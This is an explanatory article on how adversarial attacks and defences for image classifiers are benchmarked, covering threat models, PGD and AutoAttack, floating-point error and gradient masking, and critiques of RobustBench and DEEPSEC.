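# Reproducibility and numerical stability in benchmarks of adversarial attacks and defences

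## Adversarial examples, robust accuracy and computer arithmetic

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to give correct answers on inputs deliberately altered to make it fail. In a typical benchmark, researchers run attack programs that slightly alter each test image, then report the share of images that a trained classifier still labels correctly. That share depends on the classifier, but also on the attack code, the test rules and the precision of the computer's arithmetic.

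An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the usual illustration, in which a network labels a picture of a panda correctly but labels a second picture differently, though the two look identical to a human. The idea is older than deep learning. *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) describes how spammers added characters to their emails to get past filters. They were doing this well before *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a hardly perceptible change to an image could mislead a deep network.

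### Threat models and perturbation budgets

To measure robustness, we first need to define "slightly". The definition is part of the threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows and may change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences. (A defence is any change to a model or its training that is meant to make the model robust.) They argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

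The goal is usually any wrong label at all, which makes the attack untargeted. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label.

Capabilities come down, for images, to a perturbation budget ε: the largest change to an input that the threat model allows, measured in a stated norm. A norm turns a list of pixel changes into a single size. Take four pixels, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, and change them by 0.03, 0, −0.01 and 0.02. Four norms are in common use:

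- ℓ0 counts the changed pixels: 3.
- ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes: 0.06.
- ℓ2 is the ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of squares: about 0.037.
- ℓ∞ is the largest single change: 0.03.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker may change every pixel by up to ε. The usual ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, is 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-step scale of an ordinary image file. The same ε allows very different changes in different norms. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and moving all of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for these images. Some budgets are too large to be worth testing. Carlini and colleagues point out that with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey square, so no classifier can do better than guess.

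A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker lacks this access and typically sees only the model's outputs, either scores or labels. A transfer attack needs even less, because the attacker builds adversarial examples on a substitute model and then tries them on the real one. This often works because, as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) notes, classifiers with different architectures or training data often misclassify the same adversarial example. Most benchmarks assume a white-box attacker. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack, but the reverse does not hold.

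### The attack as an optimisation problem

A white-box attack is a search. Write x for the image, y for its true label, δ for the perturbation and f for the network. The attacker wants the δ that makes the network as wrong as possible without exceeding the budget:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \; L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

Here p specifies the norm, and L is the loss, which grows as the network's answer gets worse. Some attacks instead look for the smallest δ that changes the label.

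The loss is usually cross-entropy. A classifier's last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits z into probabilities, and cross-entropy is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that lands on the true class:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad L = -\log p_y$$

Suppose a classifier knows three classes and the image shows a cat.

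| | Cat (true) | Dog | Fox | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits, original image | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | |
| Probabilities | 0.936 | 0.047 | 0.017 | 0.066 |
| Logits, perturbed image | 3.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 | |
| Probabilities | 0.359 | 0.592 | 0.049 | 1.024 |

The perturbation raises the loss from 0.066 to 1.024 and changes the prediction to "dog". The logit gap Δ, the largest logit minus the second largest, is 3.0 for the original image and 0.5 for the perturbed one.

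However, cross-entropy is only a proxy for the attacker's goal of misclassification. Logits of 3.0, 2.9 and 2.9 give a loss of 1.033, higher than in the successful attack above, yet the classifier still outputs "cat". The loss also has a small gradient when the classifier is confident. Its slope with respect to each wrong class's logit equals that class's probability, which was 0.047 and 0.017 in the earlier example. These probabilities shrink exponentially as Δ grows, and can become so small that floating-point errors distort them, as Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*.

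To raise the loss, the attacker computes its gradient with respect to the image: for every pixel, the rate at which the loss changes as that pixel gets brighter. The standard method for using it is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of both attack and defence. (The name says "descent" because the method descends on the negative of the loss.) For an ℓ∞ budget, one step is

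$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} L(f(x^{t}),\, y)\big)\Big)$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient, +1 or −1, so every pixel moves by the same step size α. The projection Π then brings back any pixel that is more than ε from its original value. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.500 and the attack has moved it to 0.525. With α = 2/255 and a positive gradient, the next step moves it to about 0.533. This exceeds the limit of 0.500 + 8/255, so the projection sets it to 0.531. Attack code also clips pixels to the valid range from 0 to 1. The attack repeats the step tens or hundreds of times, usually from a random starting point within ε of the original image. An older method, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε.

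The sign step in PGD discards the size of the gradient, so a gradient of 10⁻³⁰ moves a pixel as far as a gradient of 10. A gradient of exactly zero has no sign, so the pixel does not move.

To test how well PGD finds the maximum loss, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of five images from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would find much higher losses, though they granted that isolated higher peaks might exist. The experiment is good evidence for the networks they tested, but the result does not carry over to every network. Yu and colleagues report that PGD with cross-entropy frequently overestimates robustness.

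### Why measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

In the strict sense, robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the field's main public leaderboard, notes that computing this value exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning that no efficient method is known. Benchmarks therefore use the same name for a different measure, the share of inputs still classified correctly after the attack.

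If the attack's successes are genuine, reported robust accuracy can be too high but not too low. A successful attack produces a perturbed image that anyone can measure against the budget and feed to the classifier. When an attack fails, there is no comparable evidence that the image has no adversarial example. The attack may have taken too few steps, used a poor step size or had a bug, but the benchmark still counts the failure as a success for the defence.

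Suppose a classifier correctly labels 900 of 1,000 test images before any attack, and adversarial examples exist within the budget for 500 of those 900.

| Attack | Images it fools | Reported robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect attack | 500 | 40% (the true value) |
| Good attack | 480 | 42% |
| Attack with a bug | 100 | 80% |
| Attack that does nothing | 0 | 90% |

The worst program in the table makes the defence look most robust. The attack success rate, the share of attempted inputs on which the attack succeeds, also depends on which inputs are counted. The good attack succeeds on 48% of all the images but on 53% of those the classifier originally got right, so the rate means little without its denominator.

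An attack that exceeds its perturbation budget makes a defence look too weak, but checking the size of the perturbations reveals the error. Carlini and colleagues warn that errors in applying an attack are very hard to catch and are very often the only reason it fails. Certified methods prove a lower bound on robust accuracy, but Croce and colleagues left them out of their benchmark because this bound is often far below the true value.

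Since any single attack may fail for its own reasons, a careful benchmark runs several and applies a worst-case rule: an input counts as robust only if every attack fails on it. Let c(a, xᵢ) be 1 if the classifier is still right about image xᵢ after attack a, and 0 if it is wrong. Then, over N images,

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{a}\, c(a, x_i)$$

Worst-case robust accuracy takes the minimum over attacks for each image, then averages over the images. Suppose a classifier labels ten images correctly, attack A fools it on images 1 to 4, and attack B fools it on images 4 to 7. Robust accuracy is 60% under each attack alone, so the average over the two attacks is also 60%. The worst-case figure is 30%, because only images 8, 9 and 10 survive both attacks. Adding a weak attack to the set wastes computing time and can raise the average considerably, but it cannot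 raise the worst-case figure. AutoAttack, the fixed ensemble of four attacks that RobustBench uses, follows the worst-case rule.

The rule helps only if the attacks do not all fail for the same reason. Gradient masking is a well-known reason for gradient-based attacks to fail together: adversarial examples exist, but the gradients are useless for finding them. A defence can cause it by rounding each pixel to a few levels before the image reaches the network. A tiny change to a pixel then has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, but a larger change within the perturbation budget may still flip the label. Carlini and colleagues stress that masking need not shrink the space of adversarial perturbations at all. An attacker can often get around it with black-box queries, a different loss or a transfer attack.

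Masking can also arise by accident. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) attacked undefended classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot paper. Three convolutional networks appeared to keep some robustness even against perturbations of unlimited size. This robustness could not be real, since an unlimited attacker can replace an empty bubble with a full one. It appeared because numerical error made the computed gradients zero.

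### Floating-point numbers

Computers do nearly all of this arithmetic in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation. Each number has three fields. The sign is one bit. The exponent sets the scale as a power of two, and the mantissa holds the digits after the leading 1:

$$(-1)^{\text{sign}} \times 1.\text{mantissa} \times 2^{\text{exponent}}$$

The number −192, for example, is −1.5 × 2⁷. The hardware stores the exponent with a fixed offset so that it can also represent negative exponents. *TensorFloat-32 in the A100 GPU Accelerates AI Training, HPC up to 20x*, an NVIDIA announcement by Kharya, compares a number format to a ruler, with the exponent bits determining how large an object it can measure and the mantissa bits determining how fine its markings are.

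| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Smallest normal value | Gap between 1 and the next number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (half precision) | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| TF32 | 8 | 10 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 9.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 32-bit (single precision) | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 64-bit (double precision) | 11 | 52 | about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ | 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

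TensorFloat-32 (TF32) is a reduced-precision mode in NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs), available since the Ampere generation of 2020. The inputs and outputs of an operation are ordinary 32-bit numbers, but the multiplication uses only the first 10 bits of each input's mantissa. According to *Numerical accuracy* (2026), part of the documentation for the widely used neural-network library PyTorch, TF32 is off by default for matrix multiplications and on for convolutions. Convolutions are the main operation in many image classifiers, so a benchmark may run at much lower precision than the 32 bits its user expects.

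Most real numbers fall between two representable ones, and the computer rounds to the nearer, which introduces a rounding error. *Accuracy and Stability Chapter 2* proves the standard result that, for numbers within a format's normal range, this error relative to the number itself is less than half the gap in the table's last column. Although the error is small, it can cause the addition of a small term to leave a sum unchanged. In half precision, for example, 1 + 0.0001 rounds to 1.

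It also makes the order of operations matter. Between 2,048 and 4,096, half precision can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,049, which rounds back to 2,048, and so does adding another 1. Adding the two 1s first and then 2,048 gives 2,050. NVIDIA's *Floating-Point Computation* works through a similar case in 32 bits, where every operation follows the international standard and the two sums still differ. Neural networks add up long lists of products, and different hardware and software add them in different orders. PyTorch therefore does not guarantee bitwise identical results across releases or platforms, or between an image processed alone and the same image processed in a batch.

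Below its smallest normal value, a floating-point format drops the leading 1 and represents subnormal numbers, which have fewer significant digits as they shrink. Half precision has subnormals down to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. It stores 10⁻⁵ with an error of roughly 0.1%, but 10⁻⁷ comes out 19% too large, and 10⁻⁸ underflows, meaning it is too small for the format and becomes zero. In 32-bit precision the smallest subnormal is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, but programmers can choose a faster mode that sets all subnormals to zero. Underflow happens without warning. NVIDIA's white paper on the subject states that its GPUs have no status flag to show that a calculation has overflowed, underflowed or lost accuracy.

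### Repeatable, reproducible and correct

People who call a benchmark result "reproducible" may mean different things. Repeating a run means executing the same code on the same model and data and getting the same figure. Reproducing a result means getting it again with newly written code. A correct result is close to the true robust accuracy under the stated threat model.

Papers use "reproduced" in different senses, so readers need to check which one a paper means. *Artifact Review and Badging*, from ACM, the computing society that awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, defines "reproducibility" as an independent group getting the same result with the authors' own code and data. It defines "replicability" as an independent group getting the same result after building everything itself. Until 2020 ACM used the two words the other way round, according to its *New Changes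 to Badging Terminology*.

Repeating a run bit for bit requires the same processor, compiler, compiler settings and arrangement of parallel threads, along with fixed random numbers. This is mostly a matter of discipline, but writing new code takes far more work. Carlini and colleagues mention one study of published defences in which rebuilding the defences took five times as long as attacking them, and they urge researchers to release both their code and their trained models.

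A figure can be repeatable and independently reproduced but still wrong. If all of a network's gradients underflow to zero, their signs are also zero, and PGD never leaves its starting point. If it starts from the original image, it returns that image unchanged, and the benchmark reports the classifier's ordinary accuracy as its robust accuracy. Every run will give exactly the same figure, and a second team that writes its own PGD with the same loss and number format will probably get it too. Three attacks agreed on the ballot classifiers of Mahmood and colleagues, but this was not evidence of robustness because they all ran into the same zero gradients. The attacks were PGD, a version called APGD that sets its own step size, and a variant that adds momentum to the steps.

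## How the evaluation platforms are built

Researchers who test a defence usually start from one of three kinds of platform instead of writing every attack themselves. The platforms differ in how much of the test they fix in advance. An attack library supplies attack programs and leaves the rest to the user. A leaderboard fixes the whole test, so only the model varies. An integrated system combines attacks, defended models and measurement code to run many attacks against many defences.

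| Platform | What it fixes | What the user chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Attack library | Attack code and default settings | Model, images, norm, ε, attacks, number of steps, how to combine the results |
| Leaderboard | Images, norms, ε, attacks and their settings, rules on which models may enter | Model |
| Integrated system | Attack code, measures of robustness, usually a set of defences | Which attacks, defences and budgets to run |

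### Attack libraries

CleverHans, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) are well-known attack libraries, and TorchAttacks and AdvLib are similar libraries for PyTorch models. The user typically wraps a model in an object that gives the library access to the model's outputs and gradients. The user then picks an attack and passes it images, labels and a perturbation budget.

In the RobustBench documentation, Croce and colleagues show how to attack a model with Foolbox, using 50 CIFAR-10 images. They specify that pixel values run from 0 to 1, choose PGD for the ℓ∞ norm, set ε to 8/255, and leave the number of steps and the step size at Foolbox's defaults. Foolbox returns a perturbed copy of each image and a marker showing whether the attack succeeded. Robust accuracy is 58%, or 29 of the 50 images. When they run two of AutoAttack's four components on the same images, robust accuracy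 falls to 52%, or 26 images. Neither run contains a bug, but a user who stopped after the first would have counted three too many images as robust.

The leaderboard lists the same model at 59.53%, higher than either result, because it uses the full test set. With 50 images, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. The library does not set the sample size and would also run on five images.

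Library users also have to find the defences themselves. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) considered CleverHans, Foolbox and ART for the large comparison in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, but decided to write their own platform. Each library had fewer than 10 of the 15 attacks they needed, and most of the attacks it had were white-box. The libraries included code for a few defences but did not use the original trained weights released for them.

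### Models, images and rules in RobustBench

RobustBench consists of a public leaderboard and a "model zoo", a collection of trained networks that anyone can load by name. Most of the strongest entries come from adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples that an attack generates during training.

Loading someone else's network correctly can be hard. Croce and colleagues mention small differences in architecture and in input normalisation, which shifts and rescales pixel values before the first layer. The zoo puts this step inside the model, so the attack works on raw pixels between 0 and 1. The same ε applied to normalised values would allow a different amount of change in the image. One CIFAR-10 model in the zoo divides each colour channel by about 0.25, so an ε of 8/255 after normalisation would allow a change of only about 2/255 in the original pixels.

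The software package lists 76 networks for CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ budget. One is an undefended network with 94.78% accuracy before the attack and 0.00% after it. This network is a convenient control because an attack that leaves it with substantial robust accuracy at the same budget is probably not working.

The zoo also gives designers of new attacks a wider range of defences to test against. Many had been using the same two publicly available defences, and on one of these the best and second-best attacks differed by only 0.03 percentage points. Croce and colleagues warn that some attacks may already be overfitted to those two defences.

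For CIFAR-10, the standard evaluation uses all 10,000 test images. The package's example for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, uses 5,000 images, and the user has to specify how to resize and crop them, which can affect the ranking. In 2022 the maintainers found that they had been enlarging and cropping a set of corrupted ImageNet images that were already the right size. Correcting the mistake changed the order of the top two entries on the leaderboard for those images.

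The threat model is always white-box, with a budget fixed for each dataset. For ℓ∞ attacks, the budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet. RobustBench also has rankings for common corruptions such as fog and blur. For these, the software averages accuracy over types and severities of corruption, because no attacker is searching for the worst change.

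A model must satisfy three conditions to enter:

- It must in general have non-zero gradients with respect to the input. Rounding pixels, for example, defeats gradient-based attacks, and attacks that do without gradients are less effective. An attacker can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the defence normally but substitutes a smooth function for the rounding step when computing the gradient. The right substitute depends on the defence, so BPDA is hard to standardise.
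- It must give the same output each time for the same input. Random defences make gradients noisy, and they may classify an image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so robust accuracy needs a different definition. Attackers often average gradients over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation, but this is not always enough.
- It must not run an optimisation loop when classifying an image. Some defences search for a cleaner version of each input before labelling it. Computing a gradient through every step of that search is very difficult or extremely expensive.

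Croce and colleagues say that defences outside these limits often hinder gradient-based attacks without being much more robust. They acknowledge that excluding these defences may bias the leaderboard, and promise to lift the restrictions if reliable standard tests become available.

### How AutoAttack works

AutoAttack comes from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. "Parameter-free" means that the user does not have to tune anything for each model. The four components run in this order:

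| Component | Search method | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Raises the cross-entropy loss | 100 steps, no restarts |
| Targeted APGD with the DLR loss | Pushes the image towards a chosen wrong class | 100 steps for each of nine classes |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches a chosen wrong class | 100 steps for each of nine classes |
| Square Attack | Tries random changes, using only the model's outputs | 5,000 queries |

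APGD (Auto-PGD) replaces PGD's fixed step size with one that shrinks during the run, so that early steps explore widely and later ones refine a promising perturbation. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range of a pixel, and checks its progress at set points. For a 100-step run, Croce and Hein's formula places these checks at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since then. After each halving, it returns to the best point found so far.

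The second component changes the loss. With cross-entropy, multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves every prediction unchanged but can make the gradient underflow to zero. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss avoids this problem by dividing one difference between logits by another:

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here z_y is the true class's logit, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. For the cat image, with logits of 5.0, 2.0 and 1.0, the loss is −(5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = −0.75. Multiplying all the logits by 100 does not change the loss. For the perturbed image, with logits of 3.0, 3.5 and 1.0, the loss is 0.2. The loss is positive only when the model is wrong. AutoAttack uses a targeted version whose denominator also includes the fourth-largest logit, so it needs at least four classes.

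When Croce and Hein compared attacks on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, changing the loss lowered robust accuracy more than automating the step size did. With the cross-entropy loss, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the most consistently successful version of PGD and 54.00% under APGD, which sets the step size automatically. Switching APGD to the DLR loss lowered the average to 48.53%.

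FAB and Square Attack are included because they can fail for different reasons. FAB searches for the nearest image that the model labels differently, instead of maximising a loss within the budget. It succeeds if that image is within ε. Square Attack needs no gradients, so it can still find adversarial examples when gradient masking defeats the other three.

Each component runs only on the images that survived the previous ones. This saves a lot of time and, under the worst-case rule, cannot change the result. An image that survives to the end needs 1,900 steps of gradient-based attack and up to 5,000 further queries, while one that falls to the first component needs no more than 100 steps.

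The order of the attacks affects how to interpret each attack's count of fooled images. In the documentation's 50-image example, the model initially labelled 46 images correctly. APGD with cross-entropy fooled it on 19 of these, and APGD with the DLR loss fooled it on only one of the remaining 27. This does not show that the second attack was weak, because it was not run on the 19 easier images.

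Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than 10 percentage points. They recommend AutoAttack as "the minimal test for any new defense", but do not call it the ultimate attack.

### Warnings and outside corrections

AutoAttack can overestimate a model's robustness. It reduced the robust accuracy of a defence by Xiao and colleagues from the published 52.4% to 18.50%, but more than 10 percentage points of that reduction came from Square Attack alone. This was suspicious because the white-box attacks should already have found those adversarial examples. When Croce and colleagues reran Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one, robust accuracy fell to 7.40%.

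A later version of AutoAttack shows a warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points, or 20 images in 10,000, beyond the white-box attacks. Other warnings appear when a model seems to violate the entry restrictions. The 0.2-point test is sensible and takes little compute, but it works only if Square Attack succeeds where the others fail, so it gives no warning when all four components miss the same adversarial examples.

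Anyone who finds a stronger attack on a listed model can submit the result through a template on the project's GitHub page, and the maintainers add the lower robust accuracy to the leaderboard. The leaderboard has one column for robust accuracy under AutoAttack and another for the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest that any accepted evaluation has found.

Most corrections near the top of the leaderboards are tiny. On CIFAR-100, an outside attack called MALT lowered the leader's robust accuracy from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one image. The corrections are much larger for MeanSparse, an operation added to a trained network to suppress small variations in its internal features. RobustBench lists a MeanSparse model at 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, which would put it first, but APGD with BPDA reduces this to 73.10%, which puts it second.

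The model that now ranks first, at 73.71%, is the original network, without the MeanSparse operation that the designers added. MeanSparse first appeared to raise the network's score by 1.57 points, but the corrected result is 0.61 points below the original. The same happened on CIFAR-100, where RobustBench gives a corrected figure of 42.25%, down from 44.78%, for a MeanSparse version of the leading model, which scores 42.66% without it. Much of the apparent improvement was probably gradient masking, since a smooth substitute for the added operation was enough to remove it.

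New entries need a public paper and trained weights, which the authors may share privately. The maintainers run AutoAttack themselves rather than rely on the authors' figure. They may temporarily list a model without its weights, but they mark its result as unverified.

### The leaderboard in 2026

The model with 73.71% robust accuracy was still first on the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard in April 2026. It is a very large convolutional network from a 2024 paper, trained with 300 million synthetic images, and its accuracy without an attack is 93.68%. When Croce and colleagues described the benchmark in 2021, the leading model had a robust accuracy of 66.56%. The best ImageNet model in the software package reaches 59.68% under the smaller budget of 4/255.

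Maintenance appears to have slowed. No model in the package's tables has a publication date after 2024. ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the last code change to 31 March 2025 and lists a package release from that April, which was still the latest in May 2026. The project is still usable and its older results are still informative, but a newer defence's absence from the ranking is not evidence of how strong it is.

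### Systems that run attacks against defences

Dong and colleagues' platform covers more kinds of attacker than RobustBench. They ran 15 attacks against 16 models, eight on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet, including ordinary and defended networks. The attacks were targeted and untargeted, used the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms, and assumed access ranging from the full model (white-box) to only the predicted label. The white-box attacks approximated the gradient when a defence made it unusable and averaged it when a defence made it random.

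The platform builders used the defences' original code and trained weights instead of rewriting or retraining them. A mistake in a rewritten defence can make it look weaker or stronger than the published one, and they wanted to avoid the incorrect implementations that a critic had found in DEEPSEC, an earlier integrated platform. This choice limits the comparison to defences whose code and weights have been released. Any bugs in the original code remain, but the test measures the defence that its authors built.

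Dong and colleagues report two curves for each defence rather than a single figure. One, called a security evaluation curve, plots accuracy against the perturbation budget, ε. An attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation has to run only once per image, and the software then counts how many perturbations fit within the budget at each ε. For an attack with a fixed budget, such as PGD, the software repeats the attack at different values of ε until it has narrowed down the smallest one that works.

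The other curve plots accuracy against the number of attack steps or queries. For example, a defence that falls to zero accuracy after 100 steps takes more work to attack than one that does so after 10, although their final accuracy is the same.

The accuracy curves of two defences can cross as the perturbation budget, ε, increases. TRADES and PGD-based adversarial training, for example, both train a network on adversarial examples. In white-box tests on CIFAR-10, the TRADES model was more accurate at an ε of 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15. A benchmark that tests only one of these budgets would make one method look better overall.

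The platform included a wide range of attacks, but not all were strong. Its main iterative white-box attack took only 20 steps and left a defended ensemble of three networks with 12.2% accuracy, whereas a black-box attack left it with 2.4%. The strongest single ℓ∞ attack in the platform's main comparison left the TRADES model with 55.8% accuracy, while RobustBench lists 53.08% accuracy under attack for a TRADES network with the same architecture and almost the same clean accuracy. Croce and colleagues point out that the platform omitted some of the best attacks and defences of the time and sometimes reported higher robustness than the original papers.

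The tests support RobustBench's decision to exclude random defences. Random self-ensemble, a defence that adds noise inside the network, kept 79.7% accuracy against one black-box attack but only 23.5% against the 20-step white-box attack. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the defence's random predictions, which made the black-box attack's gradient estimates unreliable. Square Attack also relies on the model's outputs, so it might be a poor check on such defences.

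Talluri (2026) tries to automate more of the evaluator's decisions with Auto-ART, an open-source program with over 50 attacks and 28 defence modules. The program first screens a model for gradient masking and estimates its robustness without attacking it. It then selects and runs attacks for several norms. Finally, it reports the average and worst results and relates them to regulatory requirements such as those of the EU AI Act.

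The quick estimate compares the distances between classes in the network's last internal layer with the spread within each class. Talluri reports that it ranks ten CIFAR-10 models in nearly the same order as AutoAttack, with a Kendall's τ of 0.82 (1 means the same order and 0 means no association). However, three of the ten robust accuracies in this comparison differ from the RobustBench package's figures for the models Talluri names. For example, Talluri lists one network at 71.07%, but the package lists it at 63.35%. With the package's figures, τ falls to about 0.56, which is too low for the estimate to replace an attack.

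The evidence for the masking detector is also weak. Talluri reports that the detector identified 92% of 12 configurations known to have masked gradients, but chose its main threshold to reach that rate on the same 12 configurations. The result therefore does not show how well the detector would work on a new model.

The main signal, the average size of the loss gradient, also fails when all the gradients underflow to zero. Auto-ART treats a value above 0.1 as a sign of masking, so a model with an average of zero passes this check. Auto-ART has two other signals, but it flags a model only when at least two of the three are positive, so both of the others would have to detect the failure. Models like the ballot classifiers, whose gradients were zero, could therefore go unflagged.

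Auto-ART's tests with several norms are more useful. Across the ten models, all trained against ℓ∞ attacks, robust accuracy was on average 23.5 percentage points lower under the worst norm than under ℓ∞ alone. The size of the drop depends on the budgets Talluri chose for the other norms, but an ℓ∞ score still describes only one threat model. Talluri acknowledges that all these tests used CIFAR-10 and that the thresholds may need changing for other datasets.

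### Fixed tests and adaptive attacks

The main disagreement about platforms like these is whether a fixed test can measure robustness at all. An adaptive attack, designed for one defence, can exploit weaknesses that a general attack is not built to find. But the skill and effort put into two adaptive attacks may differ, so their results do not give a fair comparison between two defences.

The maintainers of RobustBench argue that adaptive attacks are very time-consuming and "cannot be standardized by definition". This was a practical difficulty for RobustML, an earlier project that collected defences' claims and outsiders' attempts to refute them but did not require any baseline attack. According to Croce and colleagues, outsiders submitted evaluations too rarely for the site to give a full picture of the field.

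Letting researchers test their own defences has not worked well. Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow the guidelines for evaluating defences could overestimate robustness. They blame the lack of a procedure that works without being retuned for each model. A fixed test also removes the temptation to stop tuning the attack once the defence looks good.

The argument for adaptive attacks is that fixed tests have missed weaknesses in defences. Croce and colleagues cite work by Tramèr and others, who broke many defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. This shows that the quality of an adaptive attack depends on the skill of the person who designs it, and that a determined outsider can find many weaknesses the defence's designers missed. Designers who know the test in advance can also adjust a defence to it, deliberately or not, which is why RobustBench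 invites outside attacks.

The maintainers now describe the two approaches as complementary, and the leaderboard supports this. An AutoAttack score is an upper bound on robust accuracy, so only a low score is conclusive. The adaptive attack on the CIFAR-10 MeanSparse model lowered its measured robust accuracy by 2.18 points, slightly more than the gap between first and third place. When models score this closely, their order may depend on which of them a skilled attacker has targeted.

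In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz and colleagues (2021) doubt that RobustBench's main ranking indicates robustness in practical applications, even if the measurements are accurate. In their experiments, simple detection algorithms and human observers could identify AutoAttack's images almost perfectly at an ε of 8/255. Other attacks had similar success rates but were much harder to detect. They conclude that the standard attack is unrealistically strong.

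High detection rates against an unmodified AutoAttack are a good reason not to read the RobustBench ranking as a forecast of real attacks, especially for a system that includes a detector. They don't imply that the robust accuracies are wrong, because RobustBench tests whether an adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget, even if a detector would notice it. They also don't show that the combined system is secure, since an attacker who knew about the detector could try to evade it.

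Lorenz and colleagues also argue that results on small images, such as those in CIFAR-10, do not carry over to higher resolutions, where gradient-based attacks seem even easier to detect. RobustBench has a separate ImageNet ranking that covers higher-resolution images, but it does not address how easily the attacks can be detected.

Croce and colleagues call robustness to small ℓp perturbations necessary but not sufficient, and say that a good score does not guarantee safety in deployment. They defend the benchmark partly on the grounds that researchers also use robust models to study interpretability and transfer learning.

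Their documentation includes an example of how narrow the measure is. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, the undefended network was 74.4% accurate, while three networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks scored 38.8%, 22.0% and 31.1%. Adversarial training does help on average across all the types of corruption in that dataset, but ℓ∞ rank would be a poor basis for choosing a classifier for foggy roads.

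## Setting the test protocol: the errors in DEEPSEC

A test protocol is the set of choices that determine how attacks are run and scored: which network they target, how much they may change an image, which images count, and how to combine the results of several attacks. Outside a leaderboard such as RobustBench, the tester has to make these choices. DEEPSEC, an early integrated system, is a useful case because a published critique of it covers many ways of getting these choices wrong.

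### The platform and its findings

Ling, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *DEEPSEC*, presented the platform at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference. It has five modules:

- The attack module contains 16 attacks, eight untargeted and eight targeted.
- The defence module contains 13 defences.
- A module for attack utility has 10 measures of the adversarial examples, such as how hard they are to notice.
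- A module for defence utility has five measures of how well a defended network keeps the original's normal performance.
- The security module tests the defended networks against the attacks.

According to the project's web page, NESA's *A Uniform Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, users can find out whether a model they plan to deploy resists current attacks.

Ling and colleagues ran the platform on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and highlighted four findings. Attacks face a trade-off between causing misclassification and staying imperceptible. Most defences that claim to be universal work only against limited types of attack under restricted settings. Larger perturbations are not necessarily easier to detect. Combining several defences does not improve overall protection but does raise its lower bound. In the body of the paper, they also described all state-of-the-art defences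 as "more or less effective" against existing attacks.

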